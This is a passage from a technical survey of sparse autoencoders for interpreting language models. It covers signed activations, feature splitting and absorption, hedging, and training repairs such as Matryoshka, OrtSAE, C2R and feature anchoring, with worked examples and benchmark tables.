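Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive such a design from a standard algorithm for sparse coding. They treat the encoder as one step of the algorithm, which takes a list of raw scores $u$ and picks the strengths $f$ that minimise

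$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f - u \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(f),$$

where $R$ is the sparsity rule. If $R$ is the L1 penalty and strengths can't be negative, the answer is a ReLU shifted by $\lambda$. If $R$ counts active latents instead, the answer is JumpReLU with a threshold of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. If $R$ allows at most $k$ active latents, the answer is TopK. All three contain the ban on negative strengths as a separate condition, and dropping it from TopK gives AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ scores that are largest in size, whatever their sign. With scores of 3, $-4$, 1 and $-0.5$ and $k = 2$, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and $-4$.

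Dorrell credits Sun and colleagues with finding that the dense pairs disappear under AbsTopK, as his one-dimensional solution predicts. In the example, a signed latent that fires on 80 per cent of tokens replaces two latents that each fire on 40 per cent. Signed strengths save a place in the dictionary and put both ends of a scale under one label, but the autoencoder still has to represent the variable on almost every token.

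It is less certain whether signed strengths make a better autoencoder overall. Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU on four language models at most sparsity levels. They also found a latent that was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences, but they did not count dense pairs. In a steering test on two models, at two layers each, AbsTopK beat TopK by 0.4 to 3.1 points on HarmBench, which measures how safely a model handles harmful requests. Its scores were within about a point of those for a direction computed from labelled examples, and higher in one of the four cases.

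In contrast, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations worse than TopK on Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, an image model, even though a signed dictionary can represent twice as many directions with the same number of parameters. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflicting results. If so, the advantage of signed strengths is small enough for training details to reverse it.

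Signed strengths can also lead one latent to represent two unrelated concepts, because a model in superposition may store two rare concepts in nearly opposite directions. A standard autoencoder can give each concept its own latent, but a signed one can represent both with a single latent, using positive strengths for one and negative strengths for the other. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the fixed $k$ with separate learned thresholds for positive and negative scores, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Unrelated concepts can still share a latent in this variant.

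### Why splitting has no natural end

The L1 penalty is lower when an input that currently uses two latents gets a latent of its own. Absorption lowers the penalty in the same way, but when extra latents are available, the reduction doesn't require a hierarchy. The activation $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ from the first worked example took two latents with a total strength of 3. A new latent pointing in the activation's direction needs a strength of only 2.72, the activation's length. If there is no limit or penalty on the number of latents, the L1 penalty is therefore lowest when every input has its own.

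Inputs on the same ray, or half-line, from the offset $b$ can share a latent without any loss. They have the same direction from $b$ and differ only in distance, so one latent can rebuild them all at different strengths. Dorrell proves that the best possible dictionary of unlimited width can have one latent for each ray that the data occupy. When he tested this on points arranged in a flat cross, only four of the 30 available latents fired, one for each arm.

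With one latent per ray and a very small $\lambda$, the penalty on each input is again its distance from the offset. The best offset is therefore the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs:

$$b = \arg\min_b \sum_i \lVert x_i - b \rVert_2.$$

In one dimension this is the ordinary median, and at most two rays leave it, so the opposite pairs are a special case of the ray picture. At a larger $\lambda$, inputs within $\lambda$ of the offset get no latent, which removes some rays.

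Language data have far more rays than concepts. Suppose "French text" and "mentions a dog" are independent and usually absent, so the offset is the activation for text with neither. French text without dogs lies on one ray, and English text about dogs lies on another. French text about dogs lies on a third ray and gets its own latent. If the strengths of the two concepts vary separately, each ratio between them adds a ray. Twenty independent concepts, each either present or absent, can combine in over a million ways.

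Independent concepts survive in an optimal dictionary when the number of latents is fixed and only small changes to them are considered, but not once the dictionary can add latents for their combinations. Splitting along a hierarchy at least yields categories that a person might want, such as breeds of dog, whereas splitting by rays eventually produces a catalogue of the training data. This counts against the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that a wide enough dictionary would arrive at an ideal set of fine-grained concepts, at least for autoencoders with this penalty.

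A simple test tells whether another latent would still lower the loss. Let $e$ be the error that remains on one input, and add a latent that fires only on this input, points along $e$ and has a small strength $t$. In Dorrell's version of the loss, the squared error falls by $2\lVert e\rVert t - t^2$ and the penalty rises by $2\lambda t$. For a small enough $t$, the new latent pays for itself exactly when $\lVert e \rVert > \lambda$. More width is therefore useless only if

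$$\max_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2 \le \lambda.$$

Dorrell also proves the other direction: if a dictionary is locally optimal and passes this test, no wider dictionary can beat it.

To apply the test to the two small datasets, let $\lambda = 0.1$ and give each dataset one upward latent. The penalty makes the rebuilt value of every active input too low by 0.1, and the best offset rises until the errors average to zero. If a share $q$ of inputs sits at the lowest value, the rebuilt value there is too high by $\lambda(1-q)/q$. For the rare variable, $q = 0.6$ and the error is 0.067, which is below $\lambda$, so a second latent wouldn't help. For position in the sentence, $q = 0.2$ and the error is 0.4, which is above $\lambda$, so it would. The error equals $\lambda$ at $q = 0.5$, which is why the threshold is one half.

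Dictionaries for language models fail the test by a wide margin. At an optimum, the error along the direction of each active latent is exactly $\lambda$. If two latents with different directions are active, the error has a component of $\lambda$ along both, so its total length exceeds $\lambda$. Every input that uses two latents therefore fails. In the GPT-2 small autoencoder that Dorrell examined, the typical error along an active latent was 2.38, close to the 2.32 he calculated for $\lambda$, so the theory fits this autoencoder well in that respect. More than 18 latents are active on an average token, counting only the roughly 3,700 in his pairwise test.

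No real autoencoder reaches this endpoint. Dorrell's proof leaves out the encoder, and a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU may be unable to switch on exactly one latent for each of a million rays. A limited dictionary also has to use its latents where they reduce the loss most, so common combinations will get one long before rare ones. But the proof shows that the L1 penalty itself will not stop the splitting at the right level of detail.

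### Perfect reconstruction without true concepts

A different problem is that several dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when the data can't decide between its solutions. Tang and colleagues proved that their simplified reconstruction loss, which treats concepts one at a time, is zero exactly when

$$w_j = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,w_j)$$

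for every concept direction $w_j$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. With more latents than concepts, these equations leave many solutions open. In one of their experiments with four known concepts, the loss was close to zero although none of the learned directions matched a concept.

An example with two concepts shows how this can happen. The concepts have directions $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, and three unit-length latents point along $(1,\ 1)$, $(1,\ -1)$ and $(-1,\ 1)$. The encoder uses the same directions, followed by a ReLU. When only the first concept is present, the first two latents fire with strength 0.71 and their outputs add up to $(1,\ 0)$. When only the second is present, the first and third latents fire and their outputs add up to $(0,\ 1)$. The latents also reconstruct any mixture of the two concepts exactly, yet none has a cosine above 0.71 with either concept.

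Sparsity can rule this dictionary out, because the dictionary uses two active latents where the true concepts would need one. Under TopK with $k = 1$, a dictionary that reconstructs each concept exactly must have a decoder direction along each concept. With $k = 2$, TopK also allows the false dictionary. The freedom that Tang and colleagues describe therefore depends on how many latents an input may use compared with how many concepts it contains.

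Their theorems also hold for a narrower range of data than the general wording suggests. For $n$ concepts that are each absent from a share $S$ of inputs, the theorems bound the difference between the simplified loss and the real reconstruction error by $n^2 C (1-S)^2$, where $C$ is the largest squared error on any input. The bound requires $1 - S \le 1/n$, or roughly one concept per input at most. Their own synthetic benchmark doesn't meet this requirement, because it has 1,000 concepts, each present on about 1 per cent of inputs, or about ten per input. The formula would give $100\,C$ there, which is no constraint.

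On that benchmark, a plain TopK autoencoder still recovered 85 per cent of the concepts with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while a ReLU autoencoder recovered none. So training won't necessarily reach a false solution just because one exists, and the sparsity rule strongly affects whether it does.

### When training stops too early

Tang and colleagues trace the partial minima, where training can get stuck, to the shape of the loss. They proved that the loss is biconvex as long as the set of concepts that activates each latent stays fixed. This means it is convex in the decoder weights when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder weights when the decoder is fixed. But a point can minimize the loss over each set of weights separately without minimizing it over both together.

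Their example has two concepts, again $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, and two latents, but only the stronger latent may fire. The first latent has encoder weights $(1,\ 1)$ and decoder direction $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. The second has zero weights and never fires. The first latent fires with strength 1 for either concept, so the rebuilt activation is always $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. The squared error is 0.5 for each concept and 1 in total, although two correct latents would reduce it to zero.

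Changing only the decoder doesn't help, because the latent activates equally strongly for both concepts and the best single output is their average. Changing only the encoder doesn't help either, because the output can then only move along the line through $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, which is already the closest point on that line to both concepts. The second latent has no influence on the output, so it gets no gradient and stays dead, leaving the first to represent two unrelated concepts.

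Tang and colleagues proved that such points are common. If an encoder can divide all the concepts among its latents so that at least one latent responds to several concepts, there is a partial minimum with that division, and its loss is above zero.

Tang and colleagues' analysis suggests restarting dead latents in directions that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, as Bricken and colleagues had already done. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with 131,072 latents, the final loss fell. This supports the idea that dead latents hinder training, but a lower loss isn't evidence that the latents match concepts better. To improve that match, they propose feature anchoring, which ties some latents to directions known in advance.

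### What a new design would have to change

Each of these faults comes from an assumption built into the method. In the table, "proved" means proved only for the simplified setting given beside it, and "inferred" means the step is based on experiments or informal argument.

| Fault | Assumption behind it | Change it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A parent latent falls silent or splits into its children | Each active latent should add to the penalty, even beside its own parent or child. Proved for ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty | Stop charging extra when parent and child fire together. Inferred |
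| Splitting continues as the dictionary widens | One latent per input is better than two. Proved for an L1 penalty without an encoder | Limit the width, or reward latents that many different inputs share. Inferred |
| Dense latents form opposite pairs | Strengths can't be negative. Proved for one-dimensional data, inferred for language models | Allow signed strengths. Inferred, and supported by the report that the pairs vanish under AbsTopK |
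| Some latents fire on a large share of tokens | Every concept is rare. Inferred to be false from the deletion experiment and from latents for position and entropy | Give dense directions a part of the autoencoder that needn't be sparse, or represent them as blocks. Inferred |
| Reconstruction is perfect but the latents match no concept | Low error means that the concepts are right. Proved false for reconstruction error alone, with concepts occurring one at a time | Keep the number of active latents close to the number of concepts present, or fix some directions in advance. Inferred |
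| A latent mixes unrelated concepts while others are dead | Training finds the best dictionary. Partial minima proved to exist, inferred to trap real training | Restart dead latents or change the training procedure. Inferred, and supported by a lower loss on one model |

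## The case for keeping single directions and changing the training

Researchers who hold this view accept that the faults are real, but they blame the way the autoencoder learns directions, not the idea that a model gives each concept one direction and adds the directions up. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call splitting and absorption "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and argue that simple changes to training can overcome them.

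Most of the proposed repairs add a term to the loss, but one replaces the encoder and another changes the text that the language model reads. An autoencoder benefits from silencing a parent latent when its child is active. A repair can remove that benefit or add a penalty that outweighs it. A penalty that is too small leaves the absorption in place, and one that is too large does damage of its own.

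### Dictionaries nested inside one another

The Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and requires the early ones to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. The first $m_1$ latents form the smallest dictionary, the first $m_2$ form a larger one that contains it, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the errors of all these dictionaries:

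$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes, and the last term is a standard addition that revives dead latents. The encoder runs only once per input, so a latent has the same strength at every level.

Suppose the concepts are "animal", "dog" and "labrador", with perpendicular unit directions $a$, $p$ and $c$, and the nested dictionaries contain one, two and three latents. A labrador gives the activation $a + p + c$. The squared errors on it are:

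| Dictionary | First latent only | First two | All three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for $a$, $p$ and $c$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Labrador latent absorbs both parents | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

An ordinary autoencoder's loss includes only the reconstruction error with all three latents. That error is the same for both dictionaries, so the sparsity rule favours absorption. The Matryoshka loss adds a penalty of 3 for absorption on every labrador, because the smaller dictionaries cannot reconstruct it when the animal and dog latents are inactive.

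Matryoshka training leaves the sparsity rule unchanged, so absorption still lets the autoencoder represent a labrador with one active latent instead of three and use the other two elsewhere. The training opposes the incentive to absorb but does not remove it. It also does little to prevent absorption between a parent and child that enter at the same level, since no smaller dictionary contains the parent without the child.

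Bussmann and colleagues first looked for absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female names still fired on "Lily".

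They then trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with inner dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. On average, one latent per letter was enough, compared with three for BatchTopK. However, explained variance fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either autoencoder's reconstructed activations.

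The latents were also more useful for detection and editing. In sparse probing, which uses the single best latent to classify texts by profession, sentiment, language and the like, Matryoshka beat BatchTopK at every L0. It beat all six rival designs on two editing tests:

- Spurious correlation removal starts from a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every nurse is a woman. Researchers set the latents for gender to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession.
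- Targeted probe perturbation sets the latents for one class to zero and checks that only the probe for that class suffers.

Matryoshka autoencoders mostly held steady or improved on these measures as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the other designs often got worse. This supports the claim that the training objective, rather than width itself, causes the decline. Matryoshka autoencoders did not show the same advantage on a model trained on chess games, where results can be checked against the actual board. They recovered the board about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0.

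With three levels instead of five, the rebuilt activations preserved the model's predictions better, but absorption rose. With ten levels, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the predictions were preserved less well and the latents were harder to describe. Bussmann and colleagues also tried to stop the larger dictionaries from influencing how the smaller ones learn. This reduced absorption at low L0 but worsened results on probing and on removing spurious correlations.

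### Narrow dictionaries merge correlated concepts

In the labrador example, a single latent in the smallest dictionary can reduce its error by pointing partly towards concepts that have no latent of their own, so separate latents are not the best choice for that dictionary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*, and it is the main objection to Matryoshka autoencoders.

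The simplest case has one latent and two concepts, "dog" and "labrador". Let the latent use the same unit direction, $\cos\theta\,p + \sin\theta\,c$, for encoding and decoding. If a share $P_p$ of inputs contains a dog of another breed and a share $P_{pc}$ contains a labrador, the average squared error is

$$P_p \sin^2\theta + P_{pc}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

which is lowest at

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2P_{pc}}{P_p}.$$

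The best angle is above zero whenever labradors occur at all. With $P_p = 0.3$ and $P_{pc} = 0.1$, the values Chanin and colleagues used, the latent tilts by 17 degrees and the error falls from 0.1 to 0.07. Adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum in their tests. Training gave a similar result in one experiment, where the parent was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. The formula predicts a child component 0.24 times the size of the parent's, and in the trained latent the ratio was about a quarter.

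Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error, needs only a correlation between concepts and gets worse as the dictionary narrows. When an autoencoder has only one latent for two negatively correlated concepts, the latent learns one concept minus some of the other, and a stronger L1 penalty doesn't help. When the concepts were positively correlated but not hierarchical, a strong enough penalty did prevent hedging. Adding a second latent let the autoencoder learn both concepts correctly, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

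To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it. They also trained an unextended copy on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, training with the new latents should remove the new latents' concepts from the old ones. The researchers therefore measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two copies along the new latents' decoder directions, then subtracted the difference along random directions.

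They tried widths from 128 to 65,536 on Gemma 2 2B. Every autoencoder showed hedging, but it was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below. In one case they added a single latent, which learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

The smallest dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, with 2,048 latents, falls in the range where hedging was strong. It also has to represent the most general concepts, which are correlated with nearly everything else. The nested loss can therefore keep the "dog" latent firing on labradors while mixing some of the labrador direction into the latent's own. A first-letter absorption test would detect the improvement but not the mixing.

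### Weighting the levels

Absorption and hedging distort the encoder in opposite directions. Absorption gives the parent latent a negative weight on the child feature, so the parent doesn't fire when the child is present, while hedging gives it a positive weight. Chanin and colleagues propose balancing the two by multiplying the loss at each level by its own factor $\beta_m$. Setting every factor to 1 gives the ordinary Matryoshka loss, and setting all but the outermost to zero gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

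Chanin and colleagues tested this with one parent and three children, each present on 15 per cent of the parent's occurrences. A factor of 0.25 on the inner level made the distortions cancel almost exactly, but the children were equally common, which is unrealistic. When the children occurred on 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's occurrences, no single factor worked for all three. The best factor, about 0.17, still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common. They suggest learning a separate factor for each latent, but have not tried it.

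On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each level's factor to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiple of 0.75, the innermost level has a factor of 0.32. Averaged over ten runs, this setting beat both an ordinary autoencoder and the equal weighting on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and still scored well on absorption. However, spurious correlation removal improved with higher multiples. It should measure the same property as targeted probe perturbation, and they don't know why the two tests disagree.

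Bussmann and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about weighting. They made each level's weight proportional to the number of latents it adds, found more absorption and recommended equal weights. But that rule would give the innermost of their five levels only a seventeenth of the outermost level's weight, so a milder reduction may well help. In either case, weighting only offsets the two incentives against each other without removing them, and the correct setting depends on how often each child occurs.

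### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, locate the problem in the encoder. They keep the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions, but doubt that a single linear reading can always tell which ones. Their design uses matching pursuit, an old algorithm from signal processing:

1. Set the residual $r$ to the activation minus the offset.
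2. Take the dot product of $r$ with every direction in the dictionary and pick the latent with the largest one.
3. Use that dot product as the latent's strength, and subtract the latent's contribution from $r$.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

After each subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just used, because $d \cdot (r - (d \cdot r)\,d) = 0$ for a direction of length 1. The next latent can therefore only explain what that direction left unexplained.

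The dictionary from the first worked example, with directions $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$, shows the benefit. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the dot products are 2, 1.2 and $-1.2$, and an ordinary encoder needs an offset to suppress the false 1.2. Matching pursuit picks $d_1$ and subtracts $2d_1$, which leaves a remainder of zero, so it doesn't activate $d_2$.

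But the algorithm is greedy and never revises a choice. The activation $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ is $2d_1 + d_2$, which the ordinary encoder recovered exactly. Matching pursuit gives $d_1$ a strength of 2.6 instead of 2. The residual is then $(0,\ 0.8)$, and $d_2$ ties with $d_3$, which isn't present in the activation.

Matching pursuit makes absorption harder but doesn't remove the incentive for it. An ordinary encoder can learn a negative weight that stops the dog latent from firing on labradors. Matching pursuit encodes with the dictionary itself, so it has no separate encoder weights to learn this. But if the dictionary contains the joint direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, matching pursuit will pick that latent first on a labrador, and subtracting its contribution leaves nothing for the dog latent to respond to. The joint latent needs one step where separate latents need two, so absorption still improves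 reconstruction when steps are scarce. With steps to spare, both dictionaries reconstruct the labrador perfectly and neither has an advantage.

Costa and colleagues tested the design on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed the parents into their children. Matryoshka autoencoders kept the two levels apart but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other, although the true directions did not. Hedging would produce this pattern, because if the parent latent contains a little of every child, each child latent has to subtract its siblings' share. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the siblings as long as the siblings' true directions were not too similar.

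The evidence from trained networks comes mainly from image models. On four of them, matching pursuit reproduced more of the variation than other designs at the same L0. Its latents overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those that fired together on one input overlapped less. Of the designs tested, only matching pursuit had an error that fell steadily when the researchers allowed more latents after training. This change could make TopK autoencoders worse, because their decoders had adapted to a fixed number of latents.

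On CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space, ordinary autoencoders mostly learned latents that responded only to images or only to captions, while matching pursuit found many that responded to both. These results show that a better encoder can find structure that a linear reading misses, but they don't test how well the latents detect or steer concepts in a language model. Costa and colleagues say they did not set out to build a superior autoencoder, and warn that the design may work poorly for flat sets of categories.

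### Pushing directions apart

An absorbing latent contains its parent's direction, so the two point partly the same way. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises that similarity. For each latent, it finds the largest cosine between that latent's decoder direction and any other, squares it, and adds the average over all latents to the loss. In the dog example, the joint direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the dog direction, so each of the two latents has a squared cosine of 0.5, whereas separate latents would have 0.

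Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents would take too long, so at each step the researchers randomly divide the latents into eight groups and compare only within groups. Any two latents share a group in about one step in eight, which is often enough over a long training run. Computing the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well.

On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report 65 per cent less absorption than BatchTopK and 6 per cent better removal of spurious correlations. The penalty also reduced composition by 15 per cent. Composition is the merging of independent concepts, such as "red" and "square", into one latent for red squares. Explained variance was slightly below BatchTopK's and about 2 per cent above Matryoshka's, and scores on the other tasks were about the same.

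The sparsity rule still favours absorption here. The penalty counteracts this but doesn't remove it, and it applies to every similar pair of directions, whatever the reason for the similarity. If the language model stores two breeds of dog along overlapping directions, the penalty makes a correct dictionary score worse. Korznikov and colleagues found that their dictionaries' directions were almost as far apart as random ones. They take this as a sign of cleaner concepts, but it could also mean that the penalty has erased similarities that the model contains. In the synthetic tree of Costa and colleagues, for example, siblings were supposed to overlap.

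Related designs differ in which latents they push apart. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) describes a TopK autoencoder trained with a penalty on the squared dot products between all decoder directions, not only between nearest neighbours. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a related penalty with a nested loss. The loss trains the top-level latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, and the penalty pushes each one's encoder weights to be perpendicular to the others' decoder directions. The main observed benefit of the penalty was fewer dead latents.

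### Comparing latents across a batch

*C2R* (cross-sample consistency regularisation) bases its method on a lemma that the L1 penalty and TopK both reward splitting and absorption. The proof extends the earlier two-latent calculation to concepts whose strengths vary from input to input. That extension is weaker than it looks, because a joint latent has only one direction, so it can replace parent and child exactly only if their strengths keep the same ratio on every input.

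The proposed cure is to measure each latent over a whole batch of inputs. Let $z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s strengths across the batch, and let $j$ be the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to $i$'s. The penalty, averaged over all latents, is

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert z_j \rVert_2\big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative.

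Penalizing the sum of lengths can reverse the L1 penalty's preference for absorption. Suppose a batch of 100 tokens includes one labrador and nine dogs of other breeds. With separate latents, the dog latent fires ten times and the labrador latent once, so the lengths add up to $\sqrt{10} + 1 = 4.16$. Under full absorption they add up to $\sqrt{9} + \sqrt{2} = 4.41$. The L1 penalty is 11 with separate latents and 10.41 under full absorption, so it favors absorption. The sum of lengths favors separate latents because a square root grows slowly, so one more firing adds little to the penalty for a latent that already fires often.

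The sum does not oppose every degree of absorption, however. With $\delta$ again running from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), it rises with $\delta$ only once

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1},$$

where $A$ is the parent's total squared strength on inputs without the child and $B$ is the child's total squared strength. In the example $A = 9$ and $B = 1$, so the sum is lowest at $\delta = 0.25$ and by itself would encourage a quarter of full absorption. If the parent seldom appears without the child, the threshold is much higher. *C2R* includes a check on trained autoencoders, in which 88 per cent of 4,555 absorption pairs lay above their threshold. In those pairs the sum pulls in the right direction, but that doesn't guarantee that the absorption will disappear.

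The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ makes up for part of this gap. It is zero when the parent and child directions are perpendicular, so the full penalty is lowest when there is no absorption. It also makes the method similar to OrtSAE, but with a stronger push on latents that fire often and strongly. Without this factor, a score for how well the rebuilt activations preserve the model's predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844, because the penalty also forced unrelated latents to merge. Like OrtSAE, the method penalizes absorption without changing the sparsity rule.

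*C2R* also compares designs directly, using five training runs per design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. In the table, "nearest cosine" is the average similarity between a latent and its closest neighbour. The prediction score is 1 if the model's predictions don't change.

| Design | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Nearest cosine | Prediction score |
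|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

Matryoshka had the least absorption by a clear margin, and its loss of accuracy was tiny, though larger than the variation between runs. The intervals for OrtSAE and C2R overlap, so it isn't clear that C2R absorbs less. On both editing tests, Matryoshka scored higher than C2R, which scored higher than OrtSAE. About 4.6 per cent of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with less than 1 per cent for the other designs.

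On larger models, C2R's benefit varies. On layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, it cut absorption from 0.147 to 0.041, close to Matryoshka's 0.035. On the same layer of Qwen3 8B, absorption was below 0.01 even with BatchTopK, so there was little left to reduce. The penalty also works with other sparsity rules. Adding it to a TopK autoencoder reduced absorption from 0.268 to 0.075. Its strength still needs tuning, since doubling the chosen weight lowered absorption further but began to harm reconstruction. The penalty may also suppress distinct concepts that have similar directions.

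### Masking words in the training text

*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data but keeps the loss. The method replaces a random 30 per cent of the tokens in each training text with "..." before the language model reads it. The autoencoder then trains on the resulting activations. Because each token's activation depends on the words before it, masking changes which concepts occur together. This is intended to make latents rely less on chance co-occurrences.

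Adding masking to Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents helped most clearly at an L0 of 20. On a scale where 100 means no absorption, the score rose from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B and from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M, while explained variance fell by less than one percentage point. At an L0 of 80, masking still helped on Pythia but lowered the score on Gemma from 99.0 to 97.3. Sparse probing improved by about two points on Pythia at low L0 and gave mixed results on Gemma. Masking half the tokens reduced absorption further but also lowered explained variance more.

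Across eight datasets unlike the training text, probes built on the latents improved by 1.5 per cent on Pythia and 2.4 per cent on Gemma, though probes on the raw activations remained better. The improvement fits Narayanaswamy and colleagues' account, because any reliance of the latents on accidental correlations should hurt performance on such data.

Their explanation fits the absorption results less well. Masking can separate concepts that only tend to share a context, but not a true parent and child. Replacing the word "short" also removes its first letter, so "short" still never appears without "starts with S". At most, masking makes the pair rarer, and absorption still gives the same saving on every occurrence that remains. Some other effect must explain the better first-letter scores, and it can't be identified from the experiments.

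### Fixing some latents in advance

Tang and colleagues developed feature anchoring to deal with false dictionaries that reconstruct the activations perfectly. They reserve the first $k$ latents for concepts whose directions they already know. They then add a loss term that penalizes the squared distance between each known direction and the corresponding latent's encoder weights and decoder direction. With real data, they estimate a concept's direction by averaging the activations of one labelled class, such as all images of huskies, and scaling the result to length 1.

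They tested it on their synthetic benchmark of 1,000 concepts, the Linear Representation Bench, whose data follow the linear representation hypothesis exactly. The activations had 768 dimensions and the autoencoders 16,000 latents. As before, a concept counts as recovered at a similarity above 0.95. The researchers left the anchored concepts out of the score, so any gain had to come from the others:

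| Method | Recovered without anchoring (%) | Recovered with anchoring (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9 | 87.6 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8 | 89.4 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4 | 57.7 |
| Transcoder | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 0 | 0 |

Anchoring some concepts helps an autoencoder find others, but by less than five percentage points. The data is generated without parent and child concepts, so the benchmark can't test whether anchoring reduces absorption, or measure Matryoshka's main advantage.

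On CLIP's representations of photographs, 30 anchors raised the share of recovered classes from 0 to 24 per cent. This test again used the average of each class as the ground truth, which is the same kind of direction that the anchors supply. A latent tied to one class average may also score well on similar classes, so this is weaker evidence than the synthetic result.

In the dog example, anchoring would oppose absorption for the anchored concept. To keep the dog latent from firing on labradors, the encoder has to change its weights from $p$ to $p - c$, which adds 1 to the squared distance. Absorption would still reduce the sparsity penalty, and nothing changes for concepts without an anchor. Anchoring is therefore most useful to someone who already has labelled examples of the concepts that matter, and that person could also train a plain probe.

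*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to choose which directions to hold fixed without using labels. It addresses the problem that separate runs produce different latents even with nested training. The researchers score the latents in the smallest dictionary by their estimated effect on the language model's next-token loss, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90 per cent of the total. They then freeze those latents' encoder weights, train the rest of a new autoencoder from scratch, and repeat the cycle. After seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. New autoencoders built around these latents did better than ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on several benchmark scores.

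In the main version, the core latents don't count towards L0. The researchers chose this so that competition for active places would not distort the scores, but it also removes the incentive for absorption when the parent latent is in the core. If the dog latent is in the core, for example, silencing it when a labrador latent fires doesn't lower L0. The drawback is that the 197 core latents can fire as often as is useful in training, which risks making them dense. The researchers also built a version with a sparse core to compare designs at equal L0, and the incentive returns in that version.

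## The case for replacing directions with subspaces

A single direction can show how strongly a concept is present, but not which variety of it, such as which day of the week it is or what hue and lightness a colour has. If a model represents such a concept in two or three dimensions, a dictionary of single directions has to split it across several entries, whatever loss the autoencoder trains on. Researchers who hold this view want to change the dictionary's basic unit from a single direction to a block of directions that spans a subspace.

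### What each encoder takes for granted

For a latent to fire on only one concept, a model must arrange its concepts in a particular way, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that this arrangement depends on the encoder.

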